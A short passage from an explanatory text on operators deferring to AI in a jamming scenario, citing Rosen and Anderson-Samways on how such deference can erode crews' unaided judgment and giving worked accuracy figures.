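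The crew's own skill can decline as well. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make difficult assessments alone. If the crew's unaided accuracy fell from 75% to 65%, switching would raise its accuracy on jammed days from 60% to 64% rather than to 72%. If its unaided accuracy fell to 60%, noticing the jamming would not improve its accuracy.
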